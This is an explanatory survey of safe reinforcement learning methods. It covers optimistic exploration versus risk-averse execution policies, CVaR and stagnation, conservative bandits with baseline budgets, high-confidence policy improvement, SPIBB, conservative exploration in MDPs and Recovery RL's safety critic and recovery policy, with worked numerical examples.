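# Separating optimistic exploration from pessimistic execution in safe reinforcement learning

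## Why cautious learners stop learning, and the idea of using two policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain kinds of harm, such as a robot's collision with a person or a ruinous trade. These goals conflict because exploring freely can cause harm during learning, but an agent that takes every precaution may gather too little experience to learn its task.

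One family of proposals uses two policies. An *exploration policy* chooses actions while the agent gathers experience, and an *execution policy* (often called the "target policy") is the one engineers finally deploy. The exploration policy can take risks that the execution policy would avoid, while a safeguard, such as a learned estimate of danger or a trusted fallback, limits the harm. How much this can achieve depends on why the cautious agent was avoiding those risks.

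### Returns, costs and worst cases

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The agent usually has to estimate this function from experience, and the estimate is called a critic. An MDP with a single state, where the agent chooses an action and receives a reward each round, is called a bandit problem.

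Safety enters most often through a constrained MDP, which adds a cost to the reward. With $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, the task is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le c.$$

One could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, combining reward and safety in a single number. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons against this. First, a designer cannot check beforehand which penalty matches the safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may be unable to learn anything. Second, a fixed penalty does not keep the agent within its limits during training, even if the final policy is safe.

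A limit on the average cost still tolerates rare disasters. A policy that costs nothing in 99 episodes and 500 in the hundredth averages 5, and so meets a limit of 5. Risk-averse methods therefore look at the bad tail of the distribution, most commonly through the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst given share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, use the general formula for a reward $X$:

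$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\nu}\left\{\nu - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu - X)^+\big]\right\},$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. When $X$ varies continuously this equals the plain average of all outcomes at or below the $\alpha$-quantile. For a cost the bad outcomes are the high ones, and the average runs over the top share instead.

### An option that the agent never tries

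Suppose a bandit has two options. Option A always gives a reward of 1, while option B gives 3 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The worst 25% of B's outcomes consist of the 5% that give 0 and another 20% that give 3, so B's CVaR at that level is $(0.05 \times 0 + 0.20 \times 3)/0.25 = 2.4$. A's CVaR is 1, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at this level should choose B.

Now suppose the agent knows A, has never drawn B, and knows only that no payoff falls below 0. If it values an untried option at the worst possible payoff, it scores B at 0 and picks A. It receives 1, learns nothing about B, and so makes the same choice in every later round. Regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best allowed policy, grows by $2.85 - 1 = 1.85$ per round forever. This is called *stagnation*, where the agent stays with a poor policy because it avoids the experience that would reveal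 a better one.

One might blame the extreme assumption of a worst-case value for something never sampled. A little data does not cure the problem, however, as Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved for a sequence of agents who share their records and choose between two options with payoffs between 0 and 1. The agents score each option by a confidence bound. If an option has averaged $\hat\mu$ over $n$ draws, its upper and lower bounds are

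$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\eta/n} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat\mu - \sqrt{\eta/n},$$

cut off at 1 and 0. The parameter $\eta$ sets the width, and for any fixed $n$ the true average lies between the bounds with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2\eta}$. *Optimism* means scoring an uncertain option by the upper bound, *pessimism* by the lower one.

Suppose two options have each been drawn ten times and $\eta = 1$, so each interval extends 0.32 to either side of the average. The better option has had unlucky draws and averages 0.40, while the worse one averages 0.55. A pessimistic learner compares their lower bounds, 0.08 and 0.23, and chooses the worse option. If that option's average stays at 0.55, its lower bound rises to 0.45 after 100 draws, while the better option's stays at 0.08 because the learner never tries it. An optimistic learner also starts with the worse option, but that option's upper bound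 falls as the draws accumulate. By the 37th draw it is below the better option's upper bound of 0.72, so the learner tries the better option again.

Banihashem and colleagues showed that, with probability at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, a group made up entirely of pessimists never picks the better option, where $N_0$ is the number of initial draws of each option. This holds when there are enough initial data to make the confidence intervals informative but too few to tell the options apart. Mild and severe pessimism fail at a similar rate. So does the neutral rule of always taking the option with the best average so far, which shows that the underlying problem is a lack of exploration, not pessimism in particular. In their model, a small random fraction of sufficiently optimistic agents is enough to solve it. These agents sample the better option often enough for its record to improve,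 and everyone else, including the very pessimistic, then follows the record. This already divides the work between bold and cautious choosers who share data. However, the model leaves out the danger of exploring, because a bad draw only lowers the payoff slightly and never causes damage.

Agents that optimise CVaR can also stagnate even when their data include successful episodes. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied a common training method that runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy using only the worst share $\alpha$. In their maze, a short path to the goal passes a zone where, one time in five, a guard deducts an average of 32 points, twice the 16-point prize for arriving. A longer path avoids the guard and has the better CVaR. Early in training, up to 90% of episodes reach neither the goal nor the guard, and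 all of these end with the same low return. The worst 5% then all have the same return, so the update is exactly zero, and any episode that did find the long path falls outside the 5% and is discarded. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". With a 5% risk level, batches of 400 episodes and a quarter of the returns tied at the bottom, their bound puts the probability that the policy changes at all in a million training steps below one in ten million. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the agents that McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained on a variant of this maze sometimes took neither path.

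### Randomness and ignorance

An agent that always takes A could be refusing B because it is very averse to risk or because it has too little data on B, and its behaviour does not reveal which. If we lower the risk level from 25% to 5%, the worst 5% of B's outcomes are all zeros, so B's CVaR is 0 and A is the right choice even for an agent that knows B's odds exactly. The two options tie at a level of 7.5%. At 25%, refusing B is a mistake that a handful of draws from B would start to correct.

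Statisticians call the randomness of B's payoff *aleatoric* uncertainty, and the agent's ignorance of B's odds *epistemic* uncertainty. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, explains the difference with a biased coin. As the flips accumulate, the estimate of the probability of heads closes in on the truth, but the next flip remains as random as the first. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) draws the line in the same place: more data reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty where it was. (Usage does wander. Greenberg and colleagues attach "epistemic" to the conditions of the environment and "aleatoric" to the agent's own actions.)

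The same split appears in the safety literature under other names. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers and separated "domain risk", which comes from randomness in the environment, from "exploration risk", which applies to transitions that are both undesirable and insufficiently explored. Exploration risk is the only type in the paper's scheme that knowledge can remove. The paper gives the example of a hole in the floor. If movement is deterministic, an agent with enough experience can always walk around the hole, so it risks falling in only when it doesn't yet know enough.

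This is what makes a division of labour attractive. Aversion to aleatoric risk expresses what the designers want and belongs in the execution policy for good. Aversion to epistemic uncertainty is useful at the moment of deployment, when nobody should bet on a guess, but during learning it keeps the agent away from the data that would dissolve it. An exploration policy can therefore be drawn towards whatever is unfamiliar while the execution policy keeps its full dislike of bad odds. O'Donoghue's algorithm supplies the theoretical half of the argument for this. It scores an uncertain quantity $X$ by

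$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(X/\tau)\big],$$

with $\tau > 0$, a score that always lies at or above the average and so favours options whose value the agent does not yet know. He proved that regret then grows only with the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors, where the pessimist in the two-option example loses a constant amount every round. His agent has no safety limit and is indifferent to aleatoric risk, so the proof covers learning speed and leaves harm aside.

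The two uncertainties are harder to keep apart in practice than their definitions suggest. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that earlier methods typically handled them with separate mechanisms. A common shortcut is to estimate each and add them up, but Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis report in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration* (2024) that using the sum leads to excessive risk-taking and unstable learning. This may be because an exploration bonus based on the sum favours noisy options as well as unfamiliar ones, and the noise remains however often the agent tries them. Malekzadeh and colleagues instead estimate both uncertainties together and derive their joint effect.

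A harder problem, which no estimator removes, is that an agent can sometimes learn how dangerous an option is only by exposing itself to the danger. An agent that draws B twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one zero. The information is worth that risk if a zero is just a disappointing payoff, but if it is a wrecked robot, the exploration policy has only moved the harm from deployment into training.

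### Where the division can fall

Any such scheme has to let one policy learn from what another did, which is *off-policy learning*. The data come out in the wrong proportions, because the exploration policy $\pi_E$ takes some actions more often than the execution policy $\pi_T$ would. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each observation by the ratio of the two probabilities:

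$$w = \frac{\pi_T(a|s)}{\pi_E(a|s)}.$$

Suppose that $\pi_E$ picks A and B equally often while $\pi_T$ would pick B nine times in ten. Weighting each payoff by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities makes each payoff from B count 1.8 times and each payoff from A 0.2 times. The weighted average then equals, in expectation, what $\pi_T$ would earn. For a whole episode, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The correction fails for any action that $\pi_E$ never takes, and it becomes unreliable for those it takes rarely. If $\pi_T$ takes an action with probability 0.9 and $\pi_E$ takes it with probability 0.01, a single observation counts ninety times. An exploration policy that differs greatly from the execution policy therefore covers more of the environment but provides less information per observation about the execution policy. In the two-option example, the bold policy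 must also draw B often enough for a lower confidence bound on B's CVaR to rise above 1.

The simplest design uses two policies, an optimistic one that gathers data and a risk-averse one that learns from it. Here, avoiding safety violations during training depends entirely on how cautiously the exploration policy acts.

A second design lets the agent explore under supervision. A *safety critic* estimates the future cost, or the chance of a violation, after each proposed action. When the estimate is too high, either a filter replaces the action or a *recovery policy* takes over and steers the agent back to safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that training behind a filter can reach the same final performance as training directly under hard safety constraints. In simulated tasks, approximate filters greatly reduced training violations while matching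 or beating standard constrained methods. The filter must be permissive enough, however, because one that blocks too much recreates the agent that never tries B.

Designers can also train a policy boldly at first and cautiously later. Greenberg and colleagues start with a risk level of 100%, which averages over all episodes, and gradually lower it to the target, so that the policy learns to reach the goal before the method starts discarding good episodes. They also over-sample dangerous conditions so that the agent learns from successful strategies under bad circumstances. In maze navigation, driving and resource allocation, the combination beat the standard CVaR method both on average and in the worst cases. It requires some control over training conditions, and because the early phase is risk-neutral, it is suitable mainly when failures during training are harmless.

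One reason to explore in simulation and act cautiously in the real world is that a crash in simulation does no harm. Ray and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning already trains mostly or entirely in simulation. They expect this to change as agents take on tasks that can't be simulated well enough, especially tasks involving people, and so have to explore in the real world.

### Two tests

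A proposal of this kind has to pass two tests. The first is how often, and by how much, the agent violates the stated safety limit while it is still gathering experience. The second is whether learning stagnates, leaving the execution policy well short of the best policy the limit allows because the agent never saw the better alternative.

Each test is trivial to pass alone. An agent that does nothing rarely violates a limit, and an agent that ignores costs does not stagnate. Papers that report only the reward and cost of the final policy leave out the first test. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues built, is meant for developing agents that respect safety constraints while training. Its protocol therefore records the final policy's task performance, its compliance with the limit, and the average cost over all of training, including the early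 stages.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) reserves the term "safe exploration" for methods in which every intermediate policy is safe at every step, indefinitely. This is stricter than a standard based on an average over training, which can hide a few severe events among many uneventful episodes. The appropriate standard depends on the harm. Keramati and colleagues, who aim to learn a risk-averse policy quickly, say their method suits settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, and they leave learning both safely and quickly as an open question.

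*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* compared several existing algorithms on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 20. Two standard constrained methods and a method with no safety component repeatedly violated the limit during training, especially early on. Sauté RL, which is designed to satisfy the constraint almost surely, was much safer, but it still broke the limit in some episodes, and its reward deteriorated significantly as training went on.

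## Conservative bandits: exploring on a budget earned by a trusted baseline

Many organisations that could use a learning algorithm already have a way of doing the job that they trust to be acceptable. This *baseline policy* can be used both to measure harm and as a fallback. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Conservative Bandits* with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns money from clicks on its website. The manager suspects that other page designs would earn more, but the company cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point while testing them. A standard bandit algorithm experiments most at the start, when it has the least data, so it might break that limit early. If the company never experiments, it keeps its present design even if another would earn more.

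### How the budget works

Let option 0 be the baseline, with a known average reward $\mu_0$, and let options 1 to $K$ be the alternatives, with unknown averages $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1. If $I_s$ is the option chosen in round $s$, Wu and colleagues require that

$$\mu_{I_1} + \mu_{I_2} + \dots + \mu_{I_t} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0, \qquad t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

For Zonlex, $\alpha$ is 0.1. A violation occurs when the total drops below this line. The condition applies from the first round, so it covers all of training.

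The budget is the amount by which the total exceeds the line. Each round of the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it. A round of alternative $i$ changes it by $\mu_i - (1-\alpha)\mu_0$, which is negative if the alternative is worse than the baseline by more than the permitted fraction. If the learner knows nothing about an alternative and values it at 0, it counts one trial as lowering the budget by $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, so it must first play the baseline $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times. That is nine baseline rounds when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 99 when $\alpha = 0.01$.

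The algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), repeats four steps in every round:

1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound on the average reward of each alternative, never letting the lower bound fall below 0.
2. Propose the option with the highest upper bound.
3. Add up the current lower bounds of all the options played so far, one for each time the algorithm played them, add the lower bound of the proposed option, and subtract $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$.
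4. Play the proposed option if the result is at least 0, and the baseline otherwise.

Optimistic estimates determine which option to try, and pessimistic estimates determine whether the learner has enough budget to try it yet. The pessimist in the earlier two-option example scored option B at 0 and so never chose it. Conservative UCB also scores B at 0, but uses that score only to calculate how much budget a draw of B would use. After nine rounds of A, the budget is large enough for one draw. Step 3 also applies the latest bounds to old draws, so if B turns out well, the earlier draws of B count for more and leave more budget for exploration.

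This can still take a long time. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues gave the baseline an average reward of 0.5, one alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4, and ran some of the tests for 10,000 rounds. Under the tighter of their two formulas for the confidence bounds, an alternative whose draws average 0.6 needs 48 draws before its lower bound rises above 0. The learner needs 432 baseline rounds at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 4,752 at $\alpha = 0.01$, before it can make that many draws. It also has to divide its draws among all four alternatives, because it can't yet tell them apart. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it can make only 100 exploratory draws in 10,000 rounds, about 25 for each alternative, so the lower bound on the best one will usually still be 0 at the end. The learner would escape eventually, but over that period it does little better than the baseline.

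### What the constraint costs

With high probability, the regret of Conservative UCB after $n$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is what standard algorithms achieve without any constraint. The second is the price of safety, and it hardly grows with $n$, so the average loss per round still shrinks towards zero. Tightening $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the second term ten times larger.

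Interleaving exploration with the baseline adds a one-off term to the regret. The alternative is to play the baseline until the budget could cover any loss from an ordinary bandit algorithm, and then run that algorithm freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the main regret term by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, a factor of 20 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu_0 = 0.5$. They also prove that no algorithm satisfying the constraint can avoid worst-case added regret of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, even if the constraint applies only to the final total. The added regret is smaller in easier cases, such as when the baseline is already close to the best option and playing it loses little reward.

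The same pattern appears in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), where the learner sees only which of two options wins a comparison. Over 10,000 rounds on each of 50 problem instances, one of its conservative algorithms never violated the constraint, while the unconstrained version violated it in every setting. The conservative version had noticeably higher regret when $\alpha$ was small and there were many options, but it matched or beat the unconstrained version when $\alpha$ was at least 0.05 or there were only ten options.

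### What the budget lets through

Passing the first test on these terms is weaker than it sounds, because a learner can build up slack. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per round, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the learner plays the baseline 1,000 times. Its total is then 100 above the required minimum, which is enough for 111 rounds in a row that earn nothing. If rewards could be negative, it could instead take a single loss of 99. The limit also covers only average rewards, so it allows rare disasters, which might be acceptable for a website but not for a robot working near people.

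Later papers have tightened the budget in different ways. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives. Its baseline gives a known constant reward, so the learner knows how much budget it has built up. *SHPRR* (2026) also limits the realised shortfall, but its learner cannot play the baseline at all. The learner starts with a fixed allowance and can replenish it only by finding options that beat the baseline. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected total loss to an amount that grows logarithmically with time, rather than in proportion to time as a percentage allowance does. Its baseline is a random mixture that gives every option some chance of being played, so even baseline rounds provide information about the alternatives.

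The strictest version does not let the learner build up a budget for later exploration. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) require every round to have an expected reward of at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's. In an ordinary bandit, the learner would again be stuck with the baseline, since an unknown option valued at 0 would fail the check every time. These papers avoid this by assuming that the reward is a linear function of the action's features. An action that differs only slightly from the baseline then has nearly the same expected reward, and trying it gives information about more distant actions. The learner can therefore explore in small steps away from the baseline, provided that the linear assumption is true.

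Uncertainty about the baseline can also cause needless caution. Suppose a candidate's average is between 0.50 and 0.70 and the baseline's is between 0.45 and 0.65. Comparing the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case suggests that the candidate could be 0.15 worse. But if both estimates depend on the same unknown quantity, such as how many visitors click on anything at all, their errors move together and largely cancel in the difference. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) bounds the difference directly and reports large reductions in how often the learner falls back on the baseline.

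### Testing a candidate before deploying it

A company that doesn't want an algorithm to experiment on its customers could instead use its existing records to design a new policy, and adopt it only when the evidence is good enough. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method for this. The user chooses a minimum performance, usually that of the current policy, and an acceptable probability of error $\delta$. The method uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to find one promising candidate. It uses the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return, with importance weighting to correct for the difference between the candidate and the current policy. If the bound reaches the minimum, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays.

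The split limits the chance of accepting a bad policy to $\delta$, because the method tests a single candidate on data that played no part in choosing it. If it tested two bad policies on the same data and accepted either one that passed, that chance could be as high as $2\delta$, and a search through thousands of policies would raise it much further.

The method's weakness is that it rarely approves a policy change when data are scarce. Importance-weighted returns vary a great deal, so a bound that relies on no false assumptions about them has to be wide. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task with an underpowered car on a hill, this strict bound never led to a policy change with 50 episodes. It produced improvements with 900, or with 400 when Thomas and colleagues added cross-validation to prevent overfitting. A bound based on bootstrap resampling, which is only approximately valid,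 could allow changes with as few as 50. Measured error rates on this task were below 0.6% although the setting allowed 5%, which suggests that the tests were stricter than required. Thomas and colleagues also found no errors on a marketing task built on data from a Fortune 20 company, but they evaluated the policies in simulation, not on live customers.

One way out is to repeat the procedure, using each approved policy to collect the next batch of data. With 200 episodes and the two approximate bounds, this raised the normalised return on Mountain Car from about 0.6 to between 0.7 and 0.86. Better policies collect data from better parts of the task, which makes the next improvement easier to certify. However, the risk of approving a bad policy accumulates with each repetition. The paper originally bounded the chance of at least one bad approval by $2\delta$ over any number of repetitions.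 In *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017), Thomas corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ repetitions. At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound reaches 1 after 20 repetitions and guarantees nothing, unless the user makes each test stricter and accepts still fewer changes.

Later papers also use the train-then-test pattern. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces the current driving policy only when a bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the estimate for the current policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the pattern to fine-tuning language models, using an upper bound on a measure of unsafe behaviour instead of a lower bound on reward.

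### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A test of the whole policy is all or nothing, so one doubtful decision can sink a candidate that is better everywhere else. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, make the choice separately for each state and action. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the well-documented action with the highest estimated value. Laroche and colleagues give an example with four actions:

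| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline probability | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the best estimate, but it is based on too little data, so the action's probability stays at 0.2. A variant of the method lets the new policy lower the probability of an action with too little data, but never raise it. In the example, it would drop action 1 and give action 3 a probability of 0.8.

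Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5×5 grid where the agent moves in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They ran the experiment 100,000 times, each time with a new dataset and newly trained policies, and measured the average over all runs and over the worst 1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the recorded data beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, because one or two lucky outcomes could make a bad action look excellent if the baseline had taken it very rarely. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe even in the worst 1% of runs and came close to the optimum on large datasets. A method that planned for the worst case consistent with the data learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal. The high-confidence test was nearly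 safe but remained well short of the optimum, and it performed best with $\delta = 0.9$, which requires only 10% confidence.

SPIBB also comes with a guarantee. With probability $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

$$\frac{4\,\varepsilon\,V_{max}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \text{(estimated improvement)}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\left(2^{S+1}SA/\delta\right)}{N_\wedge}},$$

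where $V_{max}$ is the largest possible return and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. For the grid, with a discount factor of 0.95, $V_{max} = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the threshold of 20 that worked so well, the first term comes to about 128. No policy in this task can return more than 1, so the bound is useless at that setting, and the case for SPIBB's safety there rests on the experiments. They do extend to a larger task. In a simulated helicopter problem, a standard deep reinforcement learning method made the baseline significantly worse, while the SPIBB version improved the average at thresholds of 1 and above and the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 and above.

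How much copying the baseline helps depends on the baseline. When Laroche and colleagues used a poor and highly random one, ordinary reinforcement learning performed better than SPIBB on small datasets and was also safer, because almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB also requires the baseline's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for when the learner has to estimate them from the recorded data.

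*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines copying with the held-out test for one-off decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Its method finds a group of policies that all look nearly optimal, uses the baseline wherever they disagree, and then tests the resulting policy. The paper reports how often each method returns a policy worse than the baseline and how often it returns a better one, which is close to measuring both safety and stagnation. Across more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, the new method's error rate stayed at or below the permitted 5%. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than the 2015 test did. With 500 or fewer, a simpler rule that tested only the best-looking policy did better than both.

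Neither copying nor testing makes the learner try anything new, so the only exploration comes from randomness already in the baseline. If the baseline never takes an action, the records contain no evidence about it, so SPIBB never takes it either. Conservative UCB instead uses its budget to try such actions and learn about them.

### Why full reinforcement learning is harder

In a bandit, each round of playing the baseline adds to the budget, but this isn't always true when actions change the state. An exploratory action that looks harmless by itself may lead to a state from which even the baseline performs badly, so returning to the baseline may not restore the budget. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to analyse this problem.

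Garcelon and colleagues define the constraint using the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies that the algorithm has played, which it can estimate from its data. Comparing the policies' long-run average rewards would ignore the first steps after a switch, when a policy may earn far less than its average. Comparing the rewards actually received would be too strict, because even the optimal policy could break the limit through bad luck. Comparing expected rewards over all possible runs of the learning algorithm would be ideal, but the algorithm has data from only one run and can't estimate that expectation.

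The CUCRL2 algorithm builds on an existing optimistic method that plans as if the most favourable model consistent with the data were true. At the start of each phase, it computes this optimistic policy, then uses the least favourable model to calculate the least that this policy and all previous exploratory ones might earn, with an allowance for losses from switching policies in an unfavourable state. If the total meets the required minimum, the algorithm plays the optimistic policy for the whole phase. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

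CUCRL2's regret grows with the square root of the number of steps $T$, as it does for the unconstrained method. However, the number of steps spent on the baseline can also grow as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, while in a bandit it is nearly constant. Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated inventory problem in which the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 70,000 steps and 100 repetitions, it first followed the baseline, then mixed in exploratory policies, and eventually behaved like the unconstrained method. They checked the first 15,000 steps for violations and found none by CUCRL2 at any value of $\alpha$, while the unconstrained method broke the limit a significant share of the time, most often when $\alpha$ was small.

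The proof assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that any policy, however bad, will eventually get from any state to any other. The worst-case time this takes enters the bound, and Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a conservative learner can do without the assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a warehouse that can always reorder stock, but it rules out states that no policy can leave, such as that of a robot that has fallen down a stairwell. Tasks that reset after a fixed number of steps are easier because every episode begins in the same place. The problem then resembles a bandit again, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. But the budget then counts the total over whole episodes, so it doesn't prevent an accident within one. Preventing one requires a safeguard that can step in before the episode ends, for example by handing control to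 a trusted policy while that policy can still recover.

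## Recovery RL: a task policy that explores and a second policy that steers back

A safeguard that takes over partway through an episode needs a way to get back to safety, and often nobody has programmed one. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), the robot learns one. The method trains a task policy, which only maximizes reward, and a recovery policy, which takes control whenever a safety critic scores the task policy's next action as too dangerous. The paper's example is a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can try again, so a violation in training uses up learning time as well as causing damage.

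### Two earlier designs

Researchers were already training a second policy before 2020. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a forward policy to do the task and a *reset policy* to restore the starting conditions after each attempt, so that nobody has to do so by hand. The reset policy has its own value function, which estimates how well it would do from a given state. When that estimate is too low, the robot abandons the attempt before it enters a state it can't get out of. In their experiments, this greatly reduced manual resets and also led to fewer unsafe actions.

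Thananjeyan and colleagues object that a full reset can be impractical or inefficient. A robot arm that comes too close to a glass needs to back off only a few centimetres rather than return to the start.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses no second policy. Its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), first trains the robot and a safety critic where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. When the robot moves on to a task where failures matter, it executes only actions whose risk, as estimated by the critic, is below a threshold. The critic also constrains the policy's updates, which makes the policy itself safer. Srinivasan and colleagues argued that rejecting dangerous actions in advance makes a reset policy unnecessary. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and manipulation with a robotic hand, they reported substantially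 fewer safety incidents and faster learning on new tasks than with earlier methods.

A safety critic can easily become too pessimistic. If it learns from all the data, including the reckless behaviour at the start of training, it will score even a careful action as dangerous because reckless actions so often followed it. SQRL therefore trains the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy.

In SQRL, one policy must still learn both the task and caution, and the filter works only if that policy can propose an acceptable action. A robot already sliding towards an edge may need an action that its task never requires. Recovery RL keeps the critic but uses it to decide when to hand control to a separate policy.

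### How the method works

Each state either violates the constraint ($c_t = 1$) or does not ($c_t = 0$), and a violation ends the episode. The safety critic estimates the risk of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].$$

If the state is already a violation, the risk is 1 and nothing after it counts. Otherwise, the risk is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by a *risk discount* $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ between 0 and 1. A violation certain to happen $k$ steps later therefore gives a risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. With a discount of 1, the risk would be the probability that a violation ever happens.

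The equation defines each score in terms of the next one, so the critic can learn from single steps. A collision first raises the score of the action just before it, then the score of the action before that, and so on. The designer only has to label which states are violations, not which situations lead up to them.

At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it. The robot executes the action if the score is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$; otherwise, the recovery policy chooses a different one. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action.

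The recovery policy is also learned, but its objective is to minimise the critic's score. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions. In the model-free version, a neural network learns to output the action with the lowest score. In the model-based version, the robot learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, simulates many possible sequences of actions, and picks the one with the lowest total risk.

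The critic and the recovery policy start learning before the task policy does, from recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. These records need not include any successes at the task. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning once the task policy starts to explore.

The task policy explores because its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards varied actions. It is not optimistic in the way that Conservative UCB is, since it adds no bonus for options with uncertain value. The method is somewhat pessimistic about safety, since it trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate of risk.

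### How far ahead the threshold reaches

In Navigation 1, a simulated task in which a point has to get past obstacles to a goal, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a risk discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. If the proposed action would make a collision certain five steps later, its score is $0.8^5 = 0.33$, which is above the threshold, so the recovery policy takes over. If the collision is six steps away, the score is $0.8^6 = 0.26$ and the point takes the proposed action.

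The threshold therefore sets how far ahead the method reacts to danger. In this example, a robot that needs five steps to stop is safe, but recovery starts one step too late for a robot that needs six. By the same calculation, the paper's settings range from two steps ahead in a maze to eight in a task with a moving obstacle.

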